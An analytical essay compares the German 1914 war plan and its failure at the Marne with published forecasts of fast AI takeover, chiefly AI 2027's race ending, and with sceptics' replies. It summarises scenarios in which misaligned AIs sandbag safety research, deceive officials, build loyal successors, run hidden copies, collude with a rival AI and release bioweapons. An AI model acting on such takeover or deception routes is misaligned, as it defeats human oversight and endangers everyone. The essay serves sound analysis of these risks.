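# Whether forecasts of fast AI takeover repeat the errors of 1914 war planners

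## The German war plan of 1914 and the comparison with AI takeover

In August 1914 Germany went to war with a plan to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn its army east against Russia. The attack failed at the river Marne, east of Paris, in early September, and years of trench warfare followed. Some sceptics compare this plan with forecasts in which an artificial intelligence quickly takes power from humanity. They argue that the forecasters, like the German General Staff, assume that the opponent will not react, that events will follow a precise timetable and that the first move will settle the outcome. Defenders reply that the forecasts are warnings rather than plans of attack, and that an AI far more capable than any general would not necessarily make the same mistakes. Few writers make the full comparison, though many make one of these criticisms without mentioning 1914.

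A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work, including planning. In a fast takeover, a misaligned AI gains lasting control over humanity within days to a few years, too quickly for ordinary politics to correct. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals combined.

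### The plan

Germany's planners faced a war on two fronts, against France and Russia. Count Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff from 1891 to 1906, proposed to send nearly the whole army against France first, because Russia would need longer to assemble its forces. A chain of fortresses from Belfort to Verdun covered the French side of the common frontier, and he thought a frontal attack on it had little chance. The memorandum he left to his successor in December 1905, known in English as *The Schlieffen Plan (1905)*, proposed going around the fortresses through neutral Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands.

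Schlieffen wrote that "the French army must be annihilated." He assigned twenty-three army corps, twelve and a half reserve corps and eight cavalry divisions to the main attack (a corps was roughly 40,000 men). A much smaller group would stay near Metz, attack Nancy and tie down as many French troops as it could. The main force would swing like a door with its hinge at Metz. On the outer edge, eight corps would cross the river Meuse downstream of Liège on five roads, a ninth would join them from upstream of the city, and seven reserve corps would follow, most of them to confine the Belgian army in Antwerp. This wing would turn south into France and come in behind the French fortress line. If the French defended the rivers north of Paris or retreated behind them, part of the wing would pass west and south of the capital and drive them east against their own forts and the Swiss border.

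Schlieffen doubted that Germany had enough men for the plan. He put the force for the final advance at thirty-three and a half corps, with more than a third of them needed just to get round Paris and encircle it. He wanted at least eight new corps, which the army would have to raise after mobilisation began. He warned that whatever preparations were made, the attackers would find themselves too weak to continue in that direction. By his count, France had 995 battalions in its field army and Germany had 971. The plan was an attempt to win without anything like a decisive strategic advantage.

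The memorandum sets no date for victory. Stein (2021) writes in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* that the plan was to destroy the French army southwest of Paris around forty days after mobilisation. The staff fixed each day's destination in advance, which is why historians speak of a "war by timetable". The second half of the plan, the campaign against Russia, remained only an intention. The historian Terence Zuber has argued that no settled Schlieffen Plan ever existed. Most specialists rejected that claim, though they still dispute how confident the planners were.

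Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, who took over in 1906, kept the outline but changed several parts. He gave eight newly formed divisions to the defence of Alsace-Lorraine and strengthened the fortifications in East Prussia. He also decided not to invade the Netherlands, so that a blockaded Germany could go on trading through Dutch ports. That choice forced the two northernmost armies, some 600,000 men, into a gap about twelve miles wide beside the Belgian fortress of Liège, whose railway junction they needed intact. The staff therefore planned to seize Liège by surprise, at first on the eleventh day of mobilisation and in later versions on the fifth, which meant troops had to move within hours of the order. In 1913 Moltke dropped the alternative plan for a main deployment in the east, after which Germany could not fight Russia without attacking France first.

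Meanwhile, the assumption that Russia would mobilise slowly was going out of date. Schlieffen had written just after Japan defeated Russia, when Russia also faced revolution at home. By about 1910, reforms and new railways had cut Russian mobilisation time to roughly half that of 1906, and Stein recounts that German intelligence noticed. The staff still kept the forty days, even though that figure had depended on Russia being slow.

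### From Liège to the Marne

*The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)* made 2 August the first day of mobilisation, so the fortieth day was 10 September. The railways began well. *Railroads During Mobilization*, an account of the German lines in 1914, gives totals of 2,070,000 men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of material, with 563 trains a day crossing the Rhine and most of the army travelling between the fifth and the fourteenth day. That rate makes 5,630 trains over the ten days. The Evening Post's *German Mobilisation*, a 1914 newspaper report, gives a similar total of five thousand trains going west in nineteen days. Ham's *War by train timetable* gives 20,800 trains for the same number of men, presumably because it counts every journey of the mobilisation, including those that never went near the Rhine. On any of these counts the timetable held, but the trains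 were running on German track, where no enemy could interfere with them.

German troops entered Belgium on 4 August. Schlieffen had thought Belgium would probably resist, but he expected its field army to withdraw to Antwerp and thought it enough to keep Liège and Namur under watch. He even hoped that Belgium might hand over its fortresses under pressure. The latest version of the plan had allowed five days for taking the forts of Liège, but they held out until 16 August, the fifteenth day. The actual delay to the German advance was probably shorter than ten days, because trains were still bringing up the main armies until about 15 August and the main advance could hardly have started much sooner. According to The Past's *Miracle on the Marne*, the Germans weakened their right wing to deal with the Belgians, and lost 265,000 men killed, wounded and missing on all fronts in the first month.

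The invasion of Belgium also brought Britain into the war. Schlieffen had dealt with a British landing in a parenthesis, writing that the army would stop, beat the English and then carry on against the French. The British Expeditionary Force, small by continental standards, fought the German First Army at Mons on 23 August and at Le Cateau three days later, and then retreated for thirteen days. *Military Operations France and Belgium 1914* (Edmonds, 1933), the British official history, puts the distance at 136 miles in a straight line and at least two hundred as the men marched, or about fifteen miles a day. The force lost a little over fifteen thousand men but could still fight as an army. When the German advance made the Channel ports unsafe, the British staff moved the supply base to Saint-Nazaire on the Atlantic coast, shipping sixty thousand tons of stores out of Havre in four days.

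Two Russian armies marched into East Prussia in mid-August, before Russia had finished mobilising and weeks before the Germans planned to have troops to spare. Moltke took two corps from the western offensive and sent them east by train. They arrived after the German army there had won the battle of Tannenberg, and they also missed the battle of the Marne.

The right wing was wearing out. Trains could supply it only as far as the railheads, where usable track ended. Beyond them it relied on wagons, a limited number of lorries and whatever it could take from the countryside. The advance outran its supplies, although Schlieffen had written that there would hardly be a lack of food, given the wealth of Belgium and northern France. Several historians, including Martin van Creveld and John Keegan, have judged that the region's roads and railways could never have carried enough troops far enough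 and fast enough for a decisive battle if the French simply fell back. If they are right, better generalship would not have saved the plan.

By then Moltke was losing touch with his armies. From the end of August he directed the campaign from Luxembourg, far behind the right wing, with poor communications. General Alexander von Kluck, whose First Army marched on the outer edge of the wing, decided to turn southeast to pursue the retreating French. World History Encyclopedia's *First Battle of the Marne* relates that he did so without consulting Moltke, who approved the change afterwards. The turn took Kluck's army east of Paris, with its right flank facing the city.

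### Joffre's trains and Kluck's marches

The French commander-in-chief, General Joseph Joffre, had lost the opening battles along the frontier. On the evening of 25 August, the twenty-fourth day of German mobilisation, he ordered a retreat and the assembly of a new army in the west, beyond the end of the German line, where it could strike the enemy's flank. He took much of it from the other end of his front, where fortresses let fewer men hold the ground. One corps moved some 350 kilometres or more from the First Army, in the southeast, to the area of Amiens. Another moved later from the Third Army, around Verdun, to Paris.

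The second of these moves shows how much faster rail was than marching. Verdun is about 220 kilometres from Paris in a straight line. *Railroads Mobilization*, another account of the German railways, gives the average speed of a standard military train as 30 kilometres an hour. If French trains did no better, each took perhaps nine or ten hours, allowing for a longer route by rail. Moving a whole corps would have taken several days, because the trains had to be loaded and spaced along the line. Marching at the fifteen miles a day that the British managed in their retreat, the same corps would have needed nine days to cover just the straight-line distance, and would have arrived tired.

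Kluck's men had to march, because they were advancing through hostile country away from their own railways. On 3 September, the thirty-third day, his divisions marched 25 to 28 miles to catch the French Fifth Army before it could get behind the Marne, and some regiments were still on the road at two in the morning. A train at the ordinary military pace covers 28 miles in an hour and a half. Edmonds records that the divisions secured the bridges in their sector, but that the whole Fifth Army was already across.

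The capacity for such transfers was fairly new. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes van Creveld's figures, which show that a double-track line could carry twelve trains a day at the time of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and sixty on the eve of the First World War. German officers had seen railways help an attacker assemble his army, but in France they helped the defender, who was retreating onto his own network.

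Joffre's plan did not work as intended either. He had first hoped to make a stand on the Somme, but the Germans advanced too quickly, and General Michel-Joseph Maunoury's new Sixth Army in the west had to fall back on Paris. It kept growing as divisions arrived from the east. On 3 September British and French airmen saw Kluck's columns heading southeast, and the next day General Joseph Galliéni, the military governor of Paris, pressed for an attack on their exposed flank. By 5 September Maunoury had some 70,000 men, another corps was arriving, and Galliéni counted on about 150,000 in all. Kluck had left one reserve corps and a cavalry division to watch Paris. Maunoury's army ran into that corps on the afternoon of 5 September, eleven days after Joffre's order.

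The French and British turned and attacked on 6 September, along a front of 300 kilometres according to Le Gall's *Marne, Battles of the*. Kluck turned his army to face Maunoury, which opened a gap of about thirty miles between the German First and Second Armies, and British and French troops moved into it. Moltke sent a staff officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Richard Hentsch, by car to find out the state of his armies. On 9 September, after Hentsch's visit, the First and Second Armies began to withdraw. The next day was the fortieth, and the wing that was meant to destroy the French army was in retreat. Stein writes that the Germans abandoned the offensive because they lacked communication and divisions and their troops were exhausted.

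The German commanders had not expected the French to attack. In a letter quoted by HistoryNet, Moltke told his wife during the battle that French spirit, when almost extinguished, "flames up mightily". HistoryNet also quotes a letter from the Bavarian representative at headquarters, who was astonished that men could flee for ten days and then attack for three. The staff had foreseen the manoeuvre, though not the spirit the French would show. In an exercise in the summer of 1905, Schlieffen suggested that the French might respond to his right wing by sending a new army around its outer flank. A later study under Moltke found that the survivors of a defeat on the frontier could strike back from Paris.

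### The three faults, and friction

The comparison with AI uses three faults, and they fit the German plan unequally well.

The passive-opponent assumption is that the other side will keep doing what it does now after it is attacked. Schlieffen made a milder form of this mistake. He spent pages on what the French might do, including counter-attacking, holding the river Oise, retiring behind the Marne and even invading southern Germany. But he wrote that there was reason to hope they could not shift corps from the eastern forts to the threatened north "on a large scale". He also advised his successors to alter their own operations as little as possible, whichever way the French moved. The French in his memorandum therefore react, but never enough to require a different plan. An AI takeover scenario would have the same fault if governments and companies responded to the attack but never in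 a way that changed its course.

Timetable precision means treating a chain of uncertain events as a schedule, in which each step has a set day and depends on the one before. The German staff were right to trust their railway schedule. Their mistake was to plan just as exactly for the weeks after contact with the enemy, when the distance troops could march in a day depended partly on Belgian artillery and French demolitions. A forecast that gives dates does not necessarily make this mistake, since its author may offer them as an illustration without relying on them.

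The decisive first move is the expectation that the opening blow will settle the contest, so that nobody prepares properly for what comes after it. The German case is the strongest of the three here because the staff had no worked-out campaign for the east, and Stein finds no overall war plan joining the army, the navy and the economy. Yet Germany fought on for four years after the first blow failed, holding much of Belgium and northern France. The matching question for AI is whether a failed first attempt at takeover would end the danger or begin a longer struggle.

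Friction is a related but older idea. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* appeared in 1832, used the word for the accidents, delays and misunderstandings that separate war from plans on paper. It affects both sides. On the afternoon of 4 September, two senior British staff officers, meeting different French generals in different towns, agreed to incompatible plans for the same army. Sir John French, the British commander, returned to find both plans and was troubled by what looked to him like constant changes. He concluded that Joffre wanted the British further back to make room for the army from Paris, and retreated a few more miles. The French Fifth Army also fell back that night, and the two retreats widened a gap in the Allied line to about fifteen miles, with the Germans close in front of it. The Allies survived the confusion because they could still give up ground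 and lose a day, while the German schedule by then had no room for a setback of either kind.

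## What forecasts of fast AI takeover claim

The most detailed forecast of a fast takeover is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, directs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, meaning that it makes its predictions concrete by presenting them as a dated story. The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 and has two endings. A misaligned AI takes control and kills nearly everyone in the "race" ending, while people stay in charge in the "slowdown" ending.

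### The race ending of AI 2027

OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. By March 2027 they write code better than the best human programmers, and by September about 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 work at roughly fifty times human speed. Together they make a year's progress in algorithms every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Outside a narrow range of questions, the training process could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest.

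The company finds signs of this. When testers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal workings also detect thoughts of deception and takeover that its tasks don't call for. In October someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House sets up a joint committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, since the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Two changed votes would have stopped its use, and the slowdown ending branches off at this vote.

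Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. By December 2027 Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps to good advice and ordinary lobbying. In 2028 it gains control of all OpenBrain's computing power and directs factory construction in special economic zones. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace both systems with a shared one, but the new system carries out a bargain between the two misaligned AIs.

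In mid-2030 the shared AI attacks openly, releasing a biological weapon that kills most people within hours of its activation, and drones hunt down the survivors. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubts in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that such a weapon could spread unnoticed. But in the scenario, people have already lost control by the time of the attack. Kokotajlo and colleagues name December 2027, about two and a half years earlier, as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping it.

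In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI wins mainly because people have already given it power and trust. *AI 2027* notes in its short summary that getting the AI widely deployed is not very difficult, because people wanted to deploy it anyway. Germany attacked in 1914 to gain a superiority it did not have, whereas the AI attacks after it has gained one. If the forecast relies on a passive opponent, it does so in 2027 and 2028, when officials keep extending the AI's authority despite warnings. American officials and OpenBrain agree in August 2027 on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but nobody uses it in the race ending.

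AI 2027 leaves open whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything, and says its plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. This makes each conversation easier to believe, but it also means the plot depends on a great many people in government, business and the armed forces continuing to trust the system for more than two years, with no failure serious enough to change their minds.

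### A best guess, and the games behind it

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story in *AI 2027* their "best guess" and say their goal was predictive accuracy. They also call it one of many possible futures and say in a note that they hope it does not happen. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match human abilities in all areas, though their medians (the dates by which they gave this an even chance of happening) were somewhat later.

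The forecasters become less confident as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power and test scores. AI then takes one year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at every task. They thought this step could plausibly go five times faster or slower, which gives a range from about ten weeks to five years, wider than anyone on the German General Staff would have allowed for the march to Paris. They compare forecasting what happens after AI surpasses human experts to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

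In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He accepted that vague claims are more likely to be true, but thought it useful to work through specific ones even when a particular one is unlikely. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Forecasters can therefore call a detailed story their "best guess" and still expect some part of it to be wrong.

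The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems and respond to one another's moves. The human side can therefore resist if it notices something wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that running the games made them far more concrete about strategy than people usually are in such discussions. They do not report in the scenario how often the human players caught the AI, shut it down or lost. Without those results, the games are evidence that the team considered active opponents, but not that such opponents would fail. Planners can also ignore what a game reveals. Schlieffen's 1905 exercise produced the counter-move that later defeated his plan, but the staff kept the plan anyway.

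### Other accounts of takeover

The idea of a decisive strategic advantage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that an AI able to improve itself might gain one. To illustrate how an AI could turn superior intelligence into physical power, Bostrom described a takeover in four phases. Programmers build an AI that can do some AI research; it becomes better at this than they are and rapidly improves itself; it prepares in secret; and it acts openly once it no longer needs secrecy. The open phase may begin with a sudden worldwide attack.

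Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI would not need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, he assumes that AIs with roughly human abilities are working together to overthrow humanity, and considers whether they could win. He leaves aside whether AIs would want to do this.

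Karnofsky's case rests on an estimate of how many copies of an AI its developer could run. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer can afterwards use the same computers to run many copies. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that one copy would need 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population, and could pay for more with what the copies earned. The figures are rough, and he chose them to fit human-level AI arriving around 2036.

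In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs mostly behave well at first, as a population may before a revolution, while people put more of them to work. People could still attack or switch off the sites that house most of the computers, so the AIs need at least one safe "headquarters". They might get one by paying or threatening human allies, or by faking normal work on a company's own machines. From there they can recruit, earn money and build weapons until they are strong enough to attack. People might see that something was wrong and still hesitate, because the scale of the threat would be unclear and the AIs at the headquarters might be able to retaliate. Karnofsky calls these details speculative and gives no timetable, so his essay supports a forecast of fast takeover only with an added assumption about speed.

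In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagine a takeover by Sable, a company's AI. Sable secretly runs copies of itself outside the company's control, gathers money and recruits human helpers. It then causes a pandemic without revealing its role. The survivors rely on AI to find treatments and replace lost workers, so they give it more computers and robots. Eventually Sable makes itself superintelligent and no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one illustration and expect real events to unfold differently, but they are confident that the AI would win.

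| Forecast | Route to power | First openly hostile act | From that act to victory | What people do meanwhile | Status its authors give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Trust and access to government, then robots and weapons | Biological attack in mid-2030 | Hours for most victims; drones kill the rest | Protest and investigate in 2027, then hand over more power | Best guess, one of many possible futures |
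| Bostrom | Self-improvement, then secret preparation | Sudden worldwide attack | Very short, with no fixed figure | Little, because they do not know of the danger | Illustration |
| Karnofsky | Vast numbers of copies, human allies and a safe headquarters | Offensive from the headquarters | Not given | Shut down the AIs they catch, but hesitate to attack the headquarters | Conditional argument with speculative examples |
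| Yudkowsky and Soares | Hidden copies, then human dependence on AI | None that people recognise until late; the AI hides its part in the pandemic | No fixed figure | Fight the disease with the AI's help | Illustration |

None of these four forecasts presents its story as a worst case, and only *AI 2027* gives dates. In all four, the AI avoids an open fight until it expects to win. They differ over how much people know beforehand. Bostrom's AI and Sable depend on secrecy, while Karnofsky allows that people might detect the threat and still fail to stop it. In *AI 2027*, people get a detailed public warning and choose to carry on.

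### How the dates have fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the numerical predictions for 2025 in *AI 2027* with what happened, and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The result depends partly on the averaging method. Taking the fifteen predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result.

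The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI was speeding up AI research by less than they had predicted, mostly because they had overestimated the initial speedup. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete was on schedule by one comparison and at 66% of the predicted pace by another. The two comparisons differ because the graph in the original scenario contained an error.

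Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of the descriptive predictions in "AI 2027" on track, except for the size of the leading company's lead. They put the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two months, whereas the scenario's OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine. The difference matters for the takeover story because several AIs of similar strength might keep one another in check. Karnofsky thinks such a balance of power would not help people if the AIs had goals unlike ours and were willing to cooperate.

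In a note added in July, Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the overall figure to "more like 75%". By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had put it at 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

This kind of grading can test a forecast of how fast AI improves, but it can't yet test whether a takeover would succeed, because in the scenario nobody catches an AI working against its makers until September 2027, and the attack comes almost three years later. Even if the early dates all proved correct, that would not show that a takeover would succeed. The German railways kept to their timetable in August 1914, but Germany still lost the Battle of the Marne the next month.

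The forecasters have also changed their dates several times. They moved them later during 2025, and early in 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming was 2029, while Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance of full automation by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. The three work closely together and use the same model, but their medians spanned more than two years, and Kokotajlo's had shifted by about as much since the start of the year.

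The forecast dates moved again in November 2026. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had sent four researchers to the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI, though any figure from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used this finding in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) to calculate that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a level five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November.

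All the forecasters in the update now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Their different methods give median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and the August ones likewise assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could. This assumption is reasonable in a forecast of what is technically possible, but it means the dates don't account for a deliberate slowdown, which is one of the main ways people might respond.

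The evidence behind the change is hard to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but he puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

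The writer Ramez Naam disputes the trend itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that its AI completes 80% of the time. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* predicts. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, so his finding and METR's could both be correct. METR's headline figure is based on scores on well-specified tests, which Naam argues overstate AI's abilities because they leave out the messiness of ordinary work.

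Some of the new warnings concern takeover itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, who expects that AIs emerging from such a feedback loop could quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months, by May 2027, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The magazine describes that timeline as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such extreme risks in a few years. If neither event happens by then, that will count only slightly against Christiano's forecast, because he described a possibility and did not say it was the most likely outcome.

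## The sceptics' case that the forecasts repeat the errors of 1914

Hardly any critic of the takeover forecasts mentions 1914. *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, a commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, does cite the Schlieffen Plan as an example of an aggressor expecting new technology to bring a quick and easy victory, and warns governments not to expect the same of AI. The warning is about wars between states, not AI takeover. Roberts retells the German plan in an essay on AI as an existential risk, and stresses that Germany could not risk hesitating, which concerns the pressure to strike quickly more than forecasting.

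The rest of the case comes from critics who each make one part of it. None of them refers to the German plan, so comparing their arguments with it goes further than they did.

### Defences that stand still

Vitalik Buterin makes the fullest version of the charge that these forecasts assume a passive opponent in his response to *AI 2027*. He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike economic and destructive power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely improves. He finds this inconsistent with the scenario's other advances, since even the bad ending includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He admits that many of his proposed defences would be unrealistic on a short timetable in today's world, but the scenario assumes much more advanced technology.

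Buterin's main example is the biological attack forecast for 2030. An outbreak dies out when each case infects, on average, fewer than one other person. Buterin estimates that filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps could cut transmission fourfold. He estimates that tests that detect infection within hours could cut it threefold, because infected people would isolate at once, and that even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, near the top of his rough total of ten- to twentyfold. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

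For measles, that holds only near the top of his range. Textbooks usually give measles a reproduction number of 12 to 18. Dividing that number by 18 leaves 0.67 to 1, so the disease dies out or barely keeps going, but dividing it by 10 leaves 1.2 to 1.8, and the disease keeps spreading. Multiplying the effects is also correct only if each measure works equally well on whatever the others let through. If most of the remaining infections happen in homes without filters, cleaner air in offices will not cut them fourfold.

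A bigger difficulty is that measles was not designed to get past these defences, whereas an AI could pick a pathogen that spreads by another route or escapes the tests. A sceptic who forgets this also assumes a passive opponent, in this case the AI. Buterin proposes continuously sequencing the viruses in the environment in response. PCR tests detect known genetic sequences, but this would find new ones, and he thinks it would even catch several agents that are dangerous only in combination. He does not claim that his disease defences would stop mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise) or killer drones the size of mosquitoes, but he thinks neither would give the AI a sudden, clean victory.

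Buterin argues that the defences could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position if they gave its attack a high chance of even partial failure. But he says they will work only under three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and the attacking AI must not control all of them. It must be unable to hack into everyone else's defences and disable them at once. And it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to mount a defence. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments all rely on one supplier, and that pessimists give up on the other two too easily.

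On hacking, he expects defenders to win in the end. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find many flaws, but developers who have one too can find and fix them before release. He cites a decline in bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, though his figures come from a survey by an AI research tool. He expects bugs to persist where people can't say exactly what they want a program to do, and in software where security hardly matters, but he thinks neither exception covers the systems that keep people alive. He acknowledges that his view is more optimistic than the usual one among experts.

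Buterin also argues from the forecasters' own scenario, in which a hundred million copies of a superintelligence think 2,400 times as fast as people. If those copies could not produce secure code, he says, superintelligence must be much weaker than the forecasters imagine. The argument has a gap, because in the scenario's race ending the copies work for the attacker, and they might be able to write secure code but have no reason to give it to anyone else.

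He proposes countering persuasion with less centralised media and personal AI that runs on a user's own device, is loyal to that user and flags attempts at manipulation. A Taiwanese app already scans messages for rumours and suspicious links. He concedes that getting such tools to everyone within a few years would be very hard. But the important decisions in the scenario all fall within about one election cycle, so it might be enough to equip the politicians, officials and programmers who make them. Those people would still need an adviser that the hostile AI had not corrupted, and in the race ending their adviser is Agent-5, the hostile AI.

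Buterin's argument depends heavily on who else has a powerful AI. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters into buildings. This helps only if the second AI is nearly as capable as the first and works for people. In the race ending of AI 2027, the main rival to OpenBrain's AI is the Chinese one, which is also misaligned and makes a deal with it at humanity's expense.

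The evidence on how close the competitors would be is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo found a gap of two months or less between the top American companies, which supports Buterin's view. But a rival two months behind could still be far less capable. If AI systems make a year's progress in algorithms every week, as in the scenario's autumn of 2027, two months amounts to almost nine years of progress at the ordinary pace. The rival would catch up only if the leader slowed down or if further progress stopped mattering much.

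A defending AI might be at a disadvantage even against an equally capable attacker. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the defender has to obey the law while the attacker does not. The attacker also needs to succeed in only one domain, such as biology or hacking, if that is enough for a takeover. The analysis recommends several imperfect layers of defence, so that an attack has to get through all of them, and concludes that the balance remains uncertain. On that view, people could face an existential threat from hostile AIs even after researchers had learned how to build safe ones.

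Buterin accepts part of this. He writes that defence is unrealistic in exactly the cases where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. But he objects that *AI 2027* treats such a lead as settled, when people could still prevent it by spreading AI abilities more widely, strengthening defences and slowing the most dangerous development. He particularly fears the strategy of building one dominant AI and trusting it to stay friendly, because nobody could resist if it didn't. Joffre could answer the German right wing because France had its own railways and about as many battalions as Germany. Buterin in effect wants people to build up comparable means of defence before one actor gets far ahead.

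Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the world could go from basically normal to being under a superintelligence's control in a year or two, and that even a nimble and competent government would have trouble responding that quickly. This claim resembles Schlieffen's hope that the French could not shift many corps north, since both depend on how fast people can respond. Schlieffen's hope proved false because the French could move the corps by rail.

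### A perfect player and a fair coin

Many European soldiers before 1914 believed that the attacker had a large advantage, a belief political scientists call the cult of the offensive. Van Evera, who helped develop the concept, traces the rapid, decisive attacks planned by Schlieffen to such assumptions. Some people now expect a superior intelligence to have a similar advantage, large enough for it to win in a single move.

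The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues against this expectation. He considers a country that gets artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can match people across almost all mental work) before its rivals and uses it in war. He mentions the futile tactics of the First World War in passing, but not the German plan. His main point is that opponents in war quickly learn to be unpredictable. In game theory terms, they adopt mixed strategies, choosing among several moves at random with a fixed probability for each.

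The simplest illustration is the game of matching pennies. Two players each put down a coin at the same moment. Anna wins if both coins show the same side, and Ben wins if they differ. If Ben always shows heads, Anna will notice and show heads every time. But if Ben tosses his coin and leaves it as it falls, and Anna shows heads with probability *p*, she wins with probability ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is one half whatever *p* is. She could know everything about Ben's character and past play and still lose half the games on average, because she can't use any of that to predict how the coin will land.

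People are poor at being random. They avoid long runs of the same choice and fall into patterns that a good enough machine could exploit. Actually tossing the coin protects Ben, but commanders seldom choose their plans that way.

The game also gives both players the same two moves, and a stronger player might have more. Suppose Anna gets a third move that always beats heads and beats tails six times in ten. Ben's best reply is to show tails in five games out of seven, and Anna then wins about 71% of the time. If her third move always beat both heads and tails, she would win every game, however randomly Ben played. A new kind of weapon might be such a move. Anna could also change the game by looking at Ben's coin before she puts down her own, as a spy would, or by refusing to play until the odds suit her. Ben also has to know that he is playing, whereas in the takeover forecasts the AI spends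 months or years gaining power while most people think of it as a product.

Weisiger gives reasons to doubt that war offers many moves that always win. He thinks AI would gain its clearest advantage in hacking, but could not reliably break into computers cut off from every network. On the battlefield, soldiers spread out, hide and trade ground for time, so an AI attacking a prepared defence would suffer heavy losses even if it found the route that minimised them. He also expects opponents to adapt. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both sides turned to jamming equipment and simple netting. The attacker also has to keep replacing what it loses, and making decisions faster does not speed up deliveries from factories.

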